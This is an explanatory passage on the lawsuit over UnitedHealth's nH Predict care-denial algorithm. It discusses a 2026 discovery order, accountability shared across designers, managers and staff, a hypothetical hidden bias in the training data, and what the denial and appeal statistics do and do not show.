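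A judge dismissed several of the legal claims because federal law overrides them, but let the plaintiffs argue breach of contract. UnitedHealth had stated in its insurance documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide insurance claims. The case therefore depends on who made the decisions, which the plaintiffs can try to establish even if nobody can explain the program's predictions.

On 9 March 2026, in the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins ordered UnitedHealth to hand over much of what the plaintiffs had asked for, including:

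- documents on how nH Predict works, why the company developed it, and whether it was meant to replace doctors' decisions
- policies and training materials for claims involving skilled nursing facilities, going back to January 2017
- projected savings on care after hospital from the purchase of naviHealth
- records of the pay, performance reviews and discipline of staff who recommended how much care to cover
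- the membership and relevant records of UnitedHealth's internal AI review board
- contact details for the staff involved in ending coverage for 300 members of the proposed class

The order handles the problem of many hands unusually well because it covers the people who designed the program, supervised it or set the incentives, and the employees who dealt with patients. If managers penalised staff for departing from the predictions, the staff's performance records could show it. Blaming those staff for the denials would then make them a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for decisions they had little control over.

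But the judge excluded the data, rules, source code and medical guidelines behind nH Predict, because she was not persuaded that they were relevant to the contract claims. This limits what the plaintiffs can learn about a hidden variable. Suppose the training data omitted whether patients had anyone to help them at home. Patients with help could leave a nursing facility sooner, and the program would predict stays that were too short for those without help. Documents on how the program works might list its inputs and reveal the omission, but without the data the plaintiffs could not measure how many predictions the omission had distorted.

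Cofone uses the case to argue that opacity is usually a choice, since figures on denials, appeals and errors can expose a problem without revealing any code. A US Senate investigation found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care more than doubled after it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. According to the lawsuit, fewer than one in 500 patients appealed against a denial, and about nine in ten of those appeals succeeded. At those rates, 100,000 denials would lead to fewer than 200 appeals and at most about 180 reversals. Cofone concludes that the system was making errors on a large scale. The figures justify an investigation but do not prove his conclusion, because patients with the strongest cases were probably the most likely to appeal. An independent review of a random sample of denials would give a much better estimate of the error rate, also without the source code.

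UnitedHealth originally had 21 days to comply, but in May 2026 the US District Court for the District of Minnesota extended the deadline (*Order Granting Defendants’ Unopposed Motion for Extension of Time*). In August 2026, the two sides were still arguing before trial, this time over a defence that UnitedHealth wanted to add (*Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend*).
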